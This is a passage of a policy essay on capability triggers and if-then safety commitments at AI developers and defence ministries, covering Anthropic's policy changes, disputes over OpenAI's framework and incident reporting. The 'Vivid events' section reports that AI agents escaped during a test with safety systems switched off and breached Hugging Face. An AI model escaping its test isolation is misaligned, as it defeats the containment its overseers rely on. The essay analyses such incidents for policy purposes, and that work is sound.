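Crossing either one should lead to a reassessment, and the review advises against "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance once they are crossed. Their caution makes sense for AGI, where nobody knows what the right response would be. It applies less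 to a signpost like the officers' catch rate, which measures one known weakness with a known remedy.

Both triggers need sharper definitions before a government could use them. The first should specify how many projects an AI system must complete and how often it may fail. The second should specify whether AI has automated more than half of a laboratory's research if it writes nearly all the code but people choose the experiments. The laboratories can best measure this, but competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the figures. Sarma and colleagues expect outside estimates to be far less reliable, so a government that wants to use the second trigger should first secure access to the laboratories' own figures.

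Security measures should change when somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. The same reasoning applies to military AI. A state that relies on hidden missile launchers should review its plans when a rival's AI finds such launchers in a trial, without waiting for the rival to deploy it.

### If-then commitments and whether companies keep them

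Since 2023, AI developers have been experimenting with triggers for their own actions through *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a specified capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which the developer would tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. As Mengesha and colleagues note, a developer can make such a promise without predicting when the capability will arrive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies.

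Such triggers have gone off in practice. According to the international report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic's record is the best documented, mainly because the company publishes so much of it. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, aimed mostly at people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters, and that the cost was reasonable. This is fairly good evidence that a trigger can change what an organisation does, though the company was judging its own compliance.

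Under its old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and publishes regular reports on the risks.

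Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security risk had prompted the delay. A company can evidently slow down without a fixed trigger, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that it can start or end whenever it likes.

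Other companies' commitments are disputed or incomplete. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), Nolan and Forlini report a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI promised in its framework to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control, but it had assigned no tiers to its major models since publishing the framework in May. OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It assessed the models under a different framework and gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon at 25 per cent for its policy on halting development, because Amazon promised only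 to hold back deployment.

The short record so far suggests that companies keep thresholds when the required response is manageable, and avoid or abandon those that would make them stop while rivals continue. A defence ministry would face the same pressure if a trigger required it to withdraw a warning system that a rival was still using.

### Missing incidents and secret evidence

A year with no reported near misses is only weak evidence that the risk is low. With the figures used for the near miss, it would lower the optimist's probability of an AI-assisted crisis from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, or to about 14 per cent if half of all near misses stay secret.

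Officials can learn more by looking for failures than by waiting for them, for example by planting errors and protecting people who report near misses. A legal duty to report also helps, but only with the events it covers. California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026 but did not cover the breach at Hugging Face that July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). People learned of the breach because the two companies disclosed it. In November, the state's advisers recommended wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

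Secrecy can also prevent agencies and allies from combining their evidence. Suppose two allies each hold a classified report that is 1.3 times as likely to appear in the crisis scenario as otherwise. Neither report alone would change the optimist's choice of measure, but the two together would. If neither ally shares its report, both buy the wrong measure even though each has reasoned correctly.

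Allies could share the ratio, or the fact that a trigger has been crossed, without revealing the source. They would need a few cleared reviewers to check that the reports were independent. Anthropic's new policy includes a civilian version of this, in which outside experts see a risk report with few or no redactions and publish a review. The company was still running pilots when it announced the policy.

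Mengesha cites precedents from two other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain signals within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes American steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would extend reporting to rivals. The hotline is too new to judge, and a rival may use it to mislead.

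### Vivid events

A single incident can change policy more than years of reports. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* claims that there was more coordinated movement on AI safety in five days of September 2026 than in the previous twelve months, and attributes all of it to the Hugging Face breach. The breach happened during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety systems, and the company's agents escaped through an unknown software flaw. The article criticizes the proposed remedies, such as audits and a legal duty of care, for not addressing how companies isolate the models they test.

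The paper overstates the role of one incident, since it also reports that politicians cited evidence that AI models had assisted weapons research. Its point about remedies is stronger. A ministry can guard against the same mistake by asking which assumption an incident disproved and whether the proposed spending would have prevented the incident.

Analysts can also write down beforehand how likely various incidents would be in each scenario. If they had judged a certain kind of near miss 50 per cent likely in the crisis scenario and 40 per cent likely in the others, seeing one would multiply the odds of the crisis scenario by only 1.25, and the optimist's choice should stay the same however alarming the pictures are. I know of no trial showing that officials stick to such estimates under pressure.

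Ignoring vivid events would also be a mistake. The Cuban missile crisis made possible a treaty that years of quieter diplomacy had not achieved. Such opportunities may be brief, so a government should have its proposals ready before one appears.

### Contested and moved triggers

People who agreed on a threshold in advance may disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants playing senior officials had to judge the technical claim themselves, and their advice depended on what they thought AGI was.

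Anthropic had the same trouble with real models. It found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic responded by applying the safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This worked inside the company, but the uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped investing together when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

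A ministry can adopt the precautionary rule by including "cannot show that the level is safe" in the trigger. It also needs its own testers so that it does not have to rely on a contractor's claims.

The organization that sets a trigger can also change it. Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months. When the company finished one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Each change may have been sensible. Anthropic (2026) lists both on a public page, which makes it hard for the company to change a threshold quietly but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

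Outside control would do more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and to end its leaders' power to override their safety advisers. California's advisers want the state to set the baseline standards. Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans, backed by bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act. All of these are still proposals, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

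A defence ministry could not publish most of its triggers, but it could give them to a parliamentary committee or a cleared auditor. The committee or auditor would keep a record of the original levels and have to approve any change, ideally before the next exercise results came in.
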